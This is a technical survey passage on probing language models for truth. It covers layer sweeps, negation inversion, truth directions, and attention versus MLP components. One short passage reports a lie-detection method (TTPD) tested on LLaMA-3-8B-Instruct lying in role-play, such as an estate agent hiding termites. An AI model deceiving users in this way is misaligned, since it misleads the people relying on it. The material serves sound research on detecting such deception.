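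In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes for F0 to F3 reach almost perfect AUROC in the early to middle layers. Truth in F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks becomes readable much later. At layer 12, for example, the probe for single sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65. This order makes sense if the model can retrieve a city's country in a few layers but has to compute a sum or a count in several stages.

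F3 looks like a counting task but behaves like F2, probably because the model only has to check whether both cities are in the country. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find out where the difficulty begins. AUROC dropped from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and hardly changed with four or five. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the list's length.

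Even at a late layer, a probe trained on one task can fail on another. At layer 25, a probe trained on F4 scores 0.82 on F4, but one trained on F3 scores only 0.57 on it. Probes trained on two operations score below 0.65 on three. Task difficulty could therefore partly explain why *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that truth directions transfer well to logical variants of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models can solve the tasks when asked, so a weak probe on A3 may simply mean that the model never worked out the result. Harder statements are also longer, so the design can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

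### Inversion, not ignorance

The probes trained on F0 are nearly perfect on F0 from layer 4 onward. But when Poulis and colleagues applied them to the negated statements of F1, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0.

A probe that had learned nothing relevant to negated statements would score about 0.5. The F1 test set has 478 statements, half of them true, so guessing would give a score between 0.45 and 0.55 about 95% of the time. A score near 0 requires as much information as a score near 1, because the probe ranks the statements in reverse order. Multiplying that probe's outputs by −1 would make it nearly perfect for negated statements.

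Such a probe has most likely learned whether the city and the country belong together. In F0, they match in every true statement and in no false one. F1 reverses this pattern, so "Paris is not in France" is false although the pair matches, and "Paris is not in Australia" is true although it doesn't. A probe that detects this match therefore classifies F0 statements correctly but reverses the labels on F1 statements.

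The vectors in these layers may well encode that the sentence contains "not", but a linear probe could not use this to correct its output. Let the match be +1 or −1, and polarity be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth is the product of the two, and no weighted sum of them has the same sign as their product in all four cases. The model has to combine them in a later layer before a linear probe can read truth for both kinds of statement. A probe trained only on F1 avoids this problem because it can read truth from the match with its sign reversed.

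### One direction for truth and one for the match

Bürger and colleagues had described the same problem at a single layer. They approximate the activation a of each statement as

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ_i is the mean of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is the polarity. The general direction t_G points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but it points the opposite way for negated ones. The product τp shows what t_P represents:

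| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city matches the country, so t_P, despite its name, doesn't encode whether the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues write that early probes mainly capture polarity, but these probes are best understood as capturing the match, whose relation to truth depends on polarity.

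Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from statements on six topics, including cities, animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the topic left out of each fit. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

The formula also predicts how a probe trained only on affirmative statements will treat negations. For affirmative statements, p is 1, so the axis from false to true is t_G + t_P. For negated statements it is t_G − t_P. A mass-mean probe learns the affirmative axis, and the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

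(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also ranks negated statements correctly. If t_P is longer, it ranks them in reverse, and if the two are equally long, it can't separate them. Logistic regression may not find exactly the same direction, but the relative lengths of t_G and t_P should affect it similarly.

### How the balance changes with depth

Poulis and colleagues measured this balance at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by calculating the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains. To isolate this variance, they subtracted each dataset's mean and averaged over its true and false statements separately. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is shrinking.

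These shares fit the failures well. At layer 7, t_P dominates and the F0 probe is inverted. At layer 12, the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and Bürger and colleagues observed this failure at the same layer of the closely related LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. In the middle layers, the F0 probe begins to work on F1.

Marks and Tegmark had already noticed a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. In plots of the activations, the axes that separate true from false for the city statements and their negations point in opposite directions in early layers. They are at right angles around layer 12 of 40 and align in later layers. The two-direction formula accounts for all three stages. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and the variance shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine similarity between the affirmative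 and negated axes is

(share of t_G − share of t_P) / (share of t_G + share of t_P)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gives −0.58 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and values approaching +1 as t_P fades. It is encouraging that two model generations agree, although both studies used the same city statements.

It is less certain what the early direction represents. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. It could also represent how likely the text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.85 for city statements but −0.63 for their negations, so a probe for likely text would also invert on negations. The data on negation therefore can't distinguish between these two features.

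The best evidence that later layers represent something more general is from a probe trained on single sums. Its training data doesn't show which cities belong to which countries, but at layer 25 it has an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2. That average requires an AUROC of at least 0.88 on the negated statements of F1, even if the probe is perfect on F0 and F2.

### Whether truth has two dimensions

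Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers. The match dominates early in the network, the general direction dominates later, and the two are equally strong at layer 12. Researchers who studied only layer 7 could have concluded that the model represents mainly the match, and those who studied only a late layer could have concluded that truth has a single direction. On this view, the two dimensions reflect Bürger and colleagues' choice of layer, not how language models represent truth in general.

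The argument convincingly limits how broadly the word "universal" can apply, but much of the earlier work still holds. Bürger and colleagues claimed universality across models rather than across layers, and wrote that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. The account of the transition also depends on their decomposition, since the shares of t_G and t_P reveal the transition.

Part of the two-dimensional result follows from the method. For a single topic, the affirmative and negated axes are two vectors, so they can't span more than two dimensions. But the same two directions work for six topics, which the method doesn't guarantee, because the 12 axes could have pointed in 12 different directions. At layer 12, the two main directions of variation explain more than 60% of the truth-related variance. They are almost identical to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97.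 Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of comparable size.

Two directions are still only an approximation. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it failed on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own cues, which is a reason to train on several topics.

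Separating the two directions at layer 12 also helps detect lies in role-play. Bürger and colleagues trained their method, TTPD, on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested it on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's replies in scenarios such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, TTPD was 94% accurate and logistic regression 79%. On simple statements about unseen topics, the two methods were about equally accurate (94% for TTPD and 95% for logistic regression).

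Bürger and colleagues found similar subspaces in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B-Instruct. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a criterion that picks a layer within the transition in one model may do so in others. Poulis and colleagues report the variance shares for only one model, so the general direction could take over at a quite different layer in other models.

### The negation failures of 2023

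Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) drew attention to negation in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, before any of these explanations existed. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They trained it on affirmative statements, then tested it on a held-out topic and on negations from that topic. They then trained new classifiers on all the affirmative datasets plus negations from the other topic. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

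| Test topic | Layer | Affirmative statements | Negations, affirmative training only | Negations, some negated training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Scientific facts | 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Scientific facts | 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

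Poulis and colleagues note that their early-layer failure matches this observation. The symptoms are similar but occur at different depths. The inverted layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are 4 to 10 of 32, roughly the second and third tenths of the network. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last 15% of their model's layers, reasoning that a model would assess truth after processing syntax and simpler aspects of meaning. Probes trained on F0 transfer well to F1 at 90% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So probing too early can't explain the failures in LLaMA 30b, unless the transition happens far later in that model.

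The errors are also less extreme than a full inversion. A classifier that relied entirely on the match would be wrong on negations as often as it is right on affirmative statements. For scientific facts at layer 60, its accuracy on negations would be 17.4%, while a classifier that tracked truth would stay at 82.6%. The observed accuracy is 40.8%, so the classifier could be using a mixture of the two directions, with somewhat more of t_P than of t_G. However, nobody has shown that t_P is still strong at that depth in LLaMA 30b.

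The training data is a more likely explanation for the poor results in the last column. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested on negated facts, their training set contained 550 negated statements about companies and about 16,000 other statements, nearly all affirmative. A classifier that got every negated example wrong would lose only about three percentage points of training accuracy. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

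Levinstein and Herrmann also included the affirmative version of every negated test statement in this training set, which could hurt performance on the test as easily as help it. A classifier that has learned to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true may also label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, because the two sentences share much of their content.

The classifier's nonlinearity could also contribute, because it lets the classifier fit patterns specific to a topic, and affirmative examples alone do not constrain how it treats "not". The classifier also reads the last word rather than the full stop, but Levinstein and Herrmann found in initial tests that this made little difference. Model size is an unlikely cause, since a comment on the online post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that probes on LLaMA-2-70B often work well on negated statements.

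Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their classifiers were probably not finding a representation of truth. This is reasonable for the three layers they tested, but LLaMA 30b could still have such a representation, since they did not probe the middle of the network. A sweep over all 60 layers with a linear probe and balanced training data would show whether the problem was the choice of layers, the training data or the classifier.

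### A sweep that detects inversion

The usual validation sweep would not have caught the problem at layer 7, because layers 7 and 25 look equally good when the held-out data contain only affirmative city statements. The problem shows up if the researcher also validates on negated statements that are not in the training data and ranks layers by the lower of the two scores. Layer 7 then scores close to 0.

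Opposite statements that don't use negation are also a useful test. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found opposite axes for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-70B, the two axes coincide. A validation set should therefore include several kinds of opposites, and a layer that works in one model should be tested again in another, even in the same family.

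The exact layer matters less once the general direction dominates. For F0 to F3, Poulis and colleagues found that the directions in late layers are similar to one another but differ sharply from those in early layers. A researcher who wants to judge simple facts can choose one of these late layers. If the probe also has to judge sums, the layer must be deep enough for the model to have computed the result. The directions for counting and arithmetic change more from layer to layer, so these tasks need a separate layer sweep.

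## Choosing the component: residual stream, attention heads or MLP outputs

A truth signal that a probe reads in the residual stream at layer 20 may have entered the stream at layer 10. A layer sweep shows where truth is readable, but not which part of the network put it there. To find the source, researchers probe the output of a single attention head, a whole attention block or an MLP block. Probes on these outputs sometimes also detect truth better than probes on the stream, although the advantage depends on the kind of probe.

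### A sum and its terms

Suppose the attention block in layer 10 adds +2 along some direction after a true statement and −2 after a false one, and no other block adds anything along it. A probe on the residual stream can then detect the same gap of 4 at every layer from 10 onward, but a probe on the attention or MLP output of layer 20 has no gap to detect along that direction.

A signal that is obvious in one component's output can also be hard to detect once the other outputs are added to it in the residual stream. Suppose a head writes +1 for true and −1 for false into a coordinate where other blocks write topic information with a standard deviation of 5. That coordinate separates true from false perfectly in the head's output but barely separates them in the stream. Logistic regression on the whole stream can cancel the topic information, but only with enough training examples.

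A probe may be able to read truth from a component's output even if another component computed it. An MLP block computes its output from the residual stream at the same token, so it can't add information about the statement that wasn't already in the stream there. It can only make that information easier to read, for example by combining "the city matches the country" with "the sentence contains 'not'". An attention head brings in information from other tokens, but the computation may have happened at those tokens. If an MLP block at "France" computes whether the city matches the country and a head copies the result to the full stop, a researcher who probes only the full stop will credit the head with the computation.

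### One probe per head

Head-level probing for truth began with Li and colleagues. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with its true and false reference answers to get 5,918 examples. They then trained a separate linear probe for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads, using the 128 numbers the head produces at the last token of the answer. They trained the probes on four fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest.

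Probes on most heads scored close to chance. The best, on the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. TruthfulQA has more false answers than true ones (4.1 against 3.2 per question), so a probe that labels every answer false would get about 56%, still far below 83.3%. Most of the signal was in the early to middle layers, with a few heads standing out in each.

On this dataset, a single probe on the joined outputs of all the heads (131,072 numbers) reached 84.4%, only slightly better than a probe on the 128 numbers from one head. Even within that head, truth did not lie along a single direction, since a second probe restricted to directions at right angles to the first probe's still beat chance.

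### Truthful heads in related models

Fine-tuning a model seems to leave its truthful heads largely in place. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scored every head by the accuracy of its own probe at the last answer token. They gave the model a passage or image, a question and an answer, and the probe predicted whether the answer was faithful to the passage or image. Faithfulness differs from factual truth because a passage can be wrong.

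Choi and colleagues compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, two models that other researchers built from it by adding image input. The attention-head scores of Vicuna-7B and these two models had a correlation of about 0.51 to 0.64, even when Vicuna-7B was scored on a different dataset from the other two. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08.

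Despite the low correlation, Mistral could have an equally good head in the same layer under another number. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads together with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to how little fine-tuning changes the attention weights. The average difference between Vicuna and its descendants is about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral, although arbitrary numbering also inflates the second figure. They add that fine-tuning mainly changes the early layers, while 16 of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. But those layers are 22 of the model's 32, so about 14 would fall there by chance.

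A researcher who has found good heads to probe in a base model can start with the same heads in a fine-tuned version. Choi and colleagues used each head's truthfulness score to amplify the more truthful heads while the model generated text. For the image models, scores from the base model worked about as well as scores measured on the fine-tuned version.

### Heads against whole layers

The best-known comparison in favour of heads is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They wanted a probe that works on unfamiliar tasks, so they trained on 41 datasets and tested on eight others from three kinds of task that were missing from the training data. Their main model was LLaMA2-7b-chat. They built the head probe in three steps:

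1. Train a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 heads, using all the training datasets together.
2. On the validation data of each of the 41 datasets, find the heads whose probes are most accurate. Keeping just one or two heads per dataset usually worked best.
3. Remove duplicates, join the outputs of the remaining heads and train the final probe on them.

Probes on attention head outputs beat probes on the residual stream by at least three percentage points in average accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks. This held for both logistic regression and mass-mean probes, and for different numbers of training datasets.

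The head probe can read from many depths of the model at once. With two heads per dataset, it can combine up to 82 heads, or 10,496 numbers, while a layer probe usually reads the 4,096 numbers of one layer. If the layer probe here was also limited to one layer, the head probe's three-point lead could come from reading several depths rather than from reading heads. Liu, Chen and colleagues combine heads because a single layer or head may not be expressive enough, but the same reasoning would justify combining layers.

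Joining all heads gives only a small gain on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the number of sites matters little on that dataset. A probe for 41 datasets may still need different heads for different kinds of error. Comparing joined heads with joined layers, and the best single head with the best single layer, would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of component rather than the number of sites.

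### Attention at the most readable layer

A comparison within one layer avoids this problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output in 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. It uses 250 pairs of statements from CounterFact that differ only in the word that makes one of them true. The probe takes the activations at the full stop that ends each statement.

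For each component, Vicidomini subtracted the activation of the false statement from that of the true one in every pair, and took the direction along which these differences are largest. This "axis" doesn't depend on which statement in a pair is labeled "true", because swapping the labels only flips the sign of the difference. The labels are needed only to tell which end of the axis means "true". For six of the models, the table shows the AUROC on held-out pairs at the layer where the residual stream's axis works best. The last column shows the AUROC of a logistic regression probe that can use every coordinate of the stream.

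| Model | Stream, axis | Attention output, axis | MLP output, axis | Stream, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.883 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.876 | 0.898 | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.787 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| Phi-2 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.716 | 0.759 |

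Attention is ahead of the MLP in all 14 models, though in four of them the lead is smaller than 0.03, the minimum Vicidomini set for a real difference. An attention lead makes sense at a full stop, because only attention heads can move information about the statement to that token.

When both use a single axis, the attention output also beats the residual stream in every model. However, the full probe on the stream beats the attention axis in six of the 14 models and loses in eight, with an average difference below 0.01. So the stream contains about as much usable information as the attention output, but other information partly obscures it, and a single direction can't remove that interference.

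In the layers after the peak, the MLP blocks make truth harder to read along one axis. When Vicidomini set the MLP outputs to zero in the next three layers and fitted a new axis at the end, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models tested. Removing the attention outputs instead of the MLP outputs lowered it in eight of the nine. Removing only the part of the MLP output that lies along the truth axis raised the AUROC in 17 of 18 cases, but by just 0.014 on average, so most of the decline has some other cause.

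Whether an MLP block pushes towards "true" or "false" depends on the axis used to measure it. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP output pushes towards "true" by 0.57 standard deviations on an axis fitted after the block adds its output, but towards "false" by 0.41 on an axis fitted just before. The later axis partly reflects the MLP output itself, which biases the measurement towards "true". The other Qwen and Llama models in this comparison show the same reversal near their peaks.

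### MLP blocks and invented names

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that MLP blocks separated real things from invented ones far better than attention did. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real ones, and read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Their target was whether the named thing exists, which is different from whether a statement is true or an answer is correct.

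Galeone and colleagues took their main detection direction from the model's output matrix, which has one row per token and converts the final vector into next-token scores. They averaged the rows for five cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". At every layer, they measured how far the attention and MLP outputs moved the residual stream along this direction, and subtracted the average for real names from the average for invented ones. Summed over all layers, the difference was 42.3 for the MLP blocks and 7.5 for attention, a ratio they report as 5.66.

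Most of the MLP contribution comes from layers 18 to 25, each of which adds about 5 to 7. Elsewhere, however, Galeone and colleagues put the gap at any single MLP output at about 0.01, and 26 gaps of that size can't add up to 42. They may have measured the smaller gap before Gemma 2 rescales each block's output and adds it to the stream. Vicidomini found that reading the outputs before this rescaling gives badly wrong contributions.

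Attention still matters in this task. When Galeone and colleagues removed it from layer 13 onward, the model answered none of the questions about real names correctly. When they removed it only from layer 17 onward, refusals on invented names rose from 60% to 75%, and correct answers on real names fell from 100% to 95%. If each percentage comes from 20 questions, as in the paper's other small tests, the rise in refusals is three questions.

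### How both results can hold

Both studies include Gemma 2-2B-it, so the model can't explain the disagreement.

| | Vicidomini | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether a statement is true | Whether a question names something invented |
| Token | Full stop after the statement | Last token of the prompt |
| Direction | Fitted to each component separately | One direction from the output matrix |
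| Measure | AUROC at one layer | Gap between averages, summed over layers |
| Attention | 0.898 | 7.5 |
| MLP | 0.882 | 42.3 |

AUROC measures how little two classes overlap, while the gap in projected contribution measures how far apart their averages are. If an attention output always projects to 0.2 for invented names and 0.1 for real ones, its gap is only 0.1 but its AUROC is 1. An MLP output whose projection averages 10 for invented names and 5 for real ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class, has a gap 50 times larger but an AUROC of only about 0.64.

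In Galeone and colleagues' data, a single attention head in layer 9 separates invented from real names with an AUROC of 1.000, although attention contributes little to the total along their direction. A probe on the residual stream reaches 1.000 from layer 5 onward, well before the large MLP contributions in layers 18 to 25. The decomposition therefore can't show where in the model invented names first become distinguishable from real ones.

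The choice of direction probably also favours the MLP blocks. The direction is made up of words that could open a reply, and at the end of a prompt the late layers are preparing the first word. An MLP block that promotes "Unfortunately" counts as a contributor even if attention brought in the underlying fact many layers earlier. At the full stop after a finished statement, the model isn't choosing between a refusal and an answer, and an axis fitted to true and false statements isn't tied to opening words in this way.

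Attention may thus deliver the information, while MLP blocks convert it into a large effect on the output. Neither study tests this directly. A direct test would apply both measures to the same texts, using the same direction.

### A perfect detector that fails as a control

Galeone and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a direction that detects a behaviour can also control it. They computed a mass-mean direction from the model's activations for invented and real names. The activations separated the two classes perfectly, but adding the direction during generation made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the two classes had no effect.

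The perfect detection may be less impressive than it sounds, because the size of a name's input embedding, which exists before the model has computed anything, already classifies 83% of the names correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that the head in layer 9 also separates obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names are also rarer in text, so a probe could separate them by how unusual each name is.

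The direction from the output matrix worked better for controlling the model, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Galeone and colleagues compared it with a refusal direction, built in the same way from words such as "cannot", and found a cosine similarity of 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. They found similarities between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, which they read as a stable sign that detecting and refusing are separate.

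Much of that stability could come from the word lists. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. The detection direction gives each of its ten words a weight of ±1/5, and the refusal direction gives each of its eight a weight of ±1/4. If the rows for different words had equal length and stood at right angles, the shared words alone would produce

(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

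Real rows aren't exactly like this, but the same lists would give a small positive value in any model that comes close. The failed interventions are better evidence than the angle.

A mixture of the two directions, rotated 15 degrees from detection towards refusal, raised refusals from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names. On subtler inventions, such as a "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. It is unclear whether the rotation helped, because on these questions Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. In an earlier test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction did nearly as well as the rotated one, with 85% refusals against 90%.

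Li and colleagues also found that the direction that best detects truth isn't the best one for steering the model. When they shifted head outputs along the probe's own direction, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 34.8%. Shifting along the mass-mean direction raised it to 42.3%. The same kind of direction backfired on Gemma, so researchers have to intervene on a model to learn whether a direction will steer it, however the direction was built.

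### Votes from neurons and head norms

Some detectors read single numbers instead of whole vectors and need no trained classifier. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, start from the fact that an MLP output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

m = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

The "value vectors" v are columns of a weight matrix and stay the same for every text. Only the weights k change, and each k is the activation of one neuron. Their method, TruthV, uses these activations to choose among several answers to a question:

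1. Run the model on the question with each candidate answer, and record every k at the last token.
2. On 30 labelled questions, count how often each neuron has its highest activation for the correct answer.
3. Keep the best 0.1% of neurons. In Llama-2-7B, this is about 350 of 352,000.
4. On a new question, let each of these neurons vote for the answer that activates it most, and choose the answer with the most votes.

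A second version uses neurons whose activation is lowest for the correct answer, and it works about as well. The useful neurons are all in the middle and final layers.

The main alternative to TruthV is NoVo, which does the same with attention heads. It takes the norm of each head's output vector at the last token and combines the selected heads' predictions by voting. Averaged over ten multiple-choice datasets, TruthV scores between 58% and 78% across seven models, and NoVo between 52% and 72%. TruthV's average is higher on every model, by about six to ten points.

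The result is less uniform than Liu, Huang and colleagues claim. On TruthfulQA, NoVo beats TruthV on two of the seven models, including Llama-2-13B-Chat (76.6% against 70.4%), and TruthV's average lead shrinks to about two points. TruthfulQA is also the only one of the ten datasets for which the 30 labelled questions come from another dataset, so part of TruthV's usual lead may depend on selecting neurons with questions similar to the test questions. In several of the other datasets, the correct answer is the most plausible continuation of a story or dialogue, which is only loosely related to truth.

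TruthV's lead over NoVo doesn't show that MLP blocks carry more information about truth than attention heads, because NoVo uses only the norm of a head's output and discards its direction. If a head produces (3, 0) for true answers and (0, 3) for false ones, both outputs have norm 3, so NoVo can't distinguish them, but a linear probe would separate them perfectly.

Both methods also need alternatives to compare. Liu, Huang and colleagues pooled all the questions in a dataset about everyday physical tasks and found that the best neuron's activations for true and false answers overlapped heavily. The range of activations differs between questions, so only the ranking within a question is informative. A user with a single statement has nothing to rank it against. To get around this for generated responses, the researchers appended "Yes" and "No" to the response as the two candidates, which turns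 the readout into a judgement about a label.

### What each component costs

In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, picking the best of 1,024 attention heads or 352,000 MLP neurons requires more held-out data than picking the best of 32 layers. This is a larger problem than storage, which is rarely an obstacle. At two bytes per number, the activations for the 5,918 TruthfulQA examples take about 50 megabytes for one layer of the residual stream, 1.6 gigabytes for all the heads and 4.2 gigabytes for all the MLP neurons.

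For a detector with a few hundred or more labelled examples, a linear probe on the residual stream is a sensible default. In Vicidomini's comparison, it captures nearly everything the attention output offers, and Liu, Tang and Tung found that hidden states were the strongest single signal. Once the layer is chosen, adding a probe on its attention output takes little extra work. This is most likely to help when the detector has to use a single direction, as in Vicidomini's models.

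Searching individual heads makes more sense when the researcher also wants to intervene on a few of them or reuse them in fine-tuned versions of the model. It may also help a detector work across many kinds of task, although nobody has yet separated the benefit of using heads from the benefit of reading several layers. Neuron votes suit multiple-choice questions when only about 30 labelled examples are available.

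Whole MLP outputs seldom give the best detector on their own, and are mainly useful for tracing where a signal enters the residual stream. Before using them this way, a researcher should check that the recorded attention and MLP outputs add up to the change in the stream at each layer. In Gemma 2, Vicidomini's first attempt failed this check with a typical error of 94%, and reading the outputs after the rescaling step reduced the error to almost zero.

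## How instructions and judging prompts change the readout

After choosing a token, a layer and a component, a researcher must also choose the text around the statement. "The city of Paris is in France." can stand alone, follow a request to judge it, or come before an added verdict such as "correct". This choice affects the direction a probe finds and can also affect what the probe measures, because a model asked to judge the statement computes its verdict at the last token of the prompt.

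### The same sentence in three set-ups

| Set-up | Text the model processes | Token the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The city of Paris is in France. | The full stop |
| Request to judge | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | The final colon |
| Added verdict | The statement "The city of Paris is in France." is correct | "correct" |

In the second set-up, the next token is the model's own verdict. In the third, the researcher supplies the verdict and usually runs the model twice, once with "correct" and once with "incorrect".

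Adding both possible answers goes back to Burns and colleagues. Exactly one answer in each pair is right, so their method can search for a truth direction without labels. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, set out the quantity that the method minimises, averaged over all pairs:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions. The first term is small if they add up to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution in which both are always 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

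A probe that detected only the added word, "correct" or "incorrect", would reach a loss of 0, with p⁺ always 1 and p⁻ always 0. A researcher can prevent this by subtracting the average activation at "correct" from each activation at "correct", and doing the same for "incorrect". Burns and colleagues report that their method halved sensitivity to prompt wording and stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

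In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for prompting the model to consider truth. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) credits them with showing that a concept is easier to extract when the model is prompted to think about it. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that suitable prompts make the structure related to truth more consistent across subjects, so detectors trained on one subject work better on others.

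### What a request to judge changes

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares truth directions from bare statements with those from four prompts that ask the model to judge the statement. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions (tasks F0 to F2), the directions from bare statements and from "Is the following correct?" are almost at right angles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For counting and arithmetic, they become more similar in the last layers. The four differently worded prompts produce directions that closely resemble one another.

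A probe can still work under the other prompt even if it is at a right angle to the probe trained there. If true and false statements differ by (1, 1), probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested the probes trained on bare statements on prompts with the request. Performance fell sharply in some layers for F0 and F1, and in all layers for the counting tasks (F3 to F5). It fell less for the arithmetic probes, whose largest drop was for single sums at layer 12, where the probe was already weak.

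The request also makes some probes transfer better between tasks. At layer 25, it raises the average AUROC of the single-sum probe on F0 to F2 from 0.96 to 1.0. A probe trained on two operations transfers only weakly with bare statements but reaches 0.96 with a request. Counting remains difficult under every prompt. In the Gemma models, the request mainly improves transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts, so the benefit depends on the model family.

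But in some tasks, asking the model to judge correctness makes truth readable only at a later layer or lowers the peak AUROC. With the prompt "Is the following correct?", the probe for three operations reaches an AUROC of only 0.59 on its own task at layer 25.

### Separating the request from the answer cue

The bare statement and the judging prompt differ in several ways at once. Poulis and colleagues ran controls that change one part at a time:

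| Prompt | Direction compared with the bare statement | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Request, statement, "Answer:" | Very different | Often better to simple facts |
| Request, statement, "Answer." | Very different | Not reported |
| Request, statement | Similar | Not reported |
| "Read the following sentence.", statement, "Answer:" | Different, but less so | Like the bare statement |
| "Green table running bright.", statement, "Answer:" | Different, but less so | Like the bare statement |

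Replacing the colon with a full stop has little effect on the direction, but removing "Answer" brings it close to that of the bare statement. The last token is then the statement's own full stop, although the model has already processed the request by that point. Much of the change in direction therefore seems to come from moving the readout to a token where an answer should come next.

The "Answer" cue isn't enough to improve transfer, since the last two prompts contain it and transfer no better than the bare statement. Transfer improves when the prompt contains both the request and the cue, which is also when we would most expect the model to compute a verdict.

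### Truth or the coming verdict

If a model judges 95% of statements correctly, a probe that detects only the model's upcoming verdict will predict truth with 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment showed that such a verdict can be read at the final colon, so high accuracy at this token is weak evidence that the probe has found anything besides the verdict.

This could also explain the improved transfer. Sums and city locations have little in common, but in both cases the prompt leads the model to accept or reject a statement, so a direction for acceptance would work for both. That direction would have to represent something more general than a single answer word, because prompts that request "TRUE" or "FALSE" and prompts that request "Yes" or "No" give similar directions.

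One of the prompts complicates this explanation because it asks whether the model can evaluate the statement, and a literal "yes" would fit true and false statements alike. The models may have treated the question as a request to judge the statement, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers.

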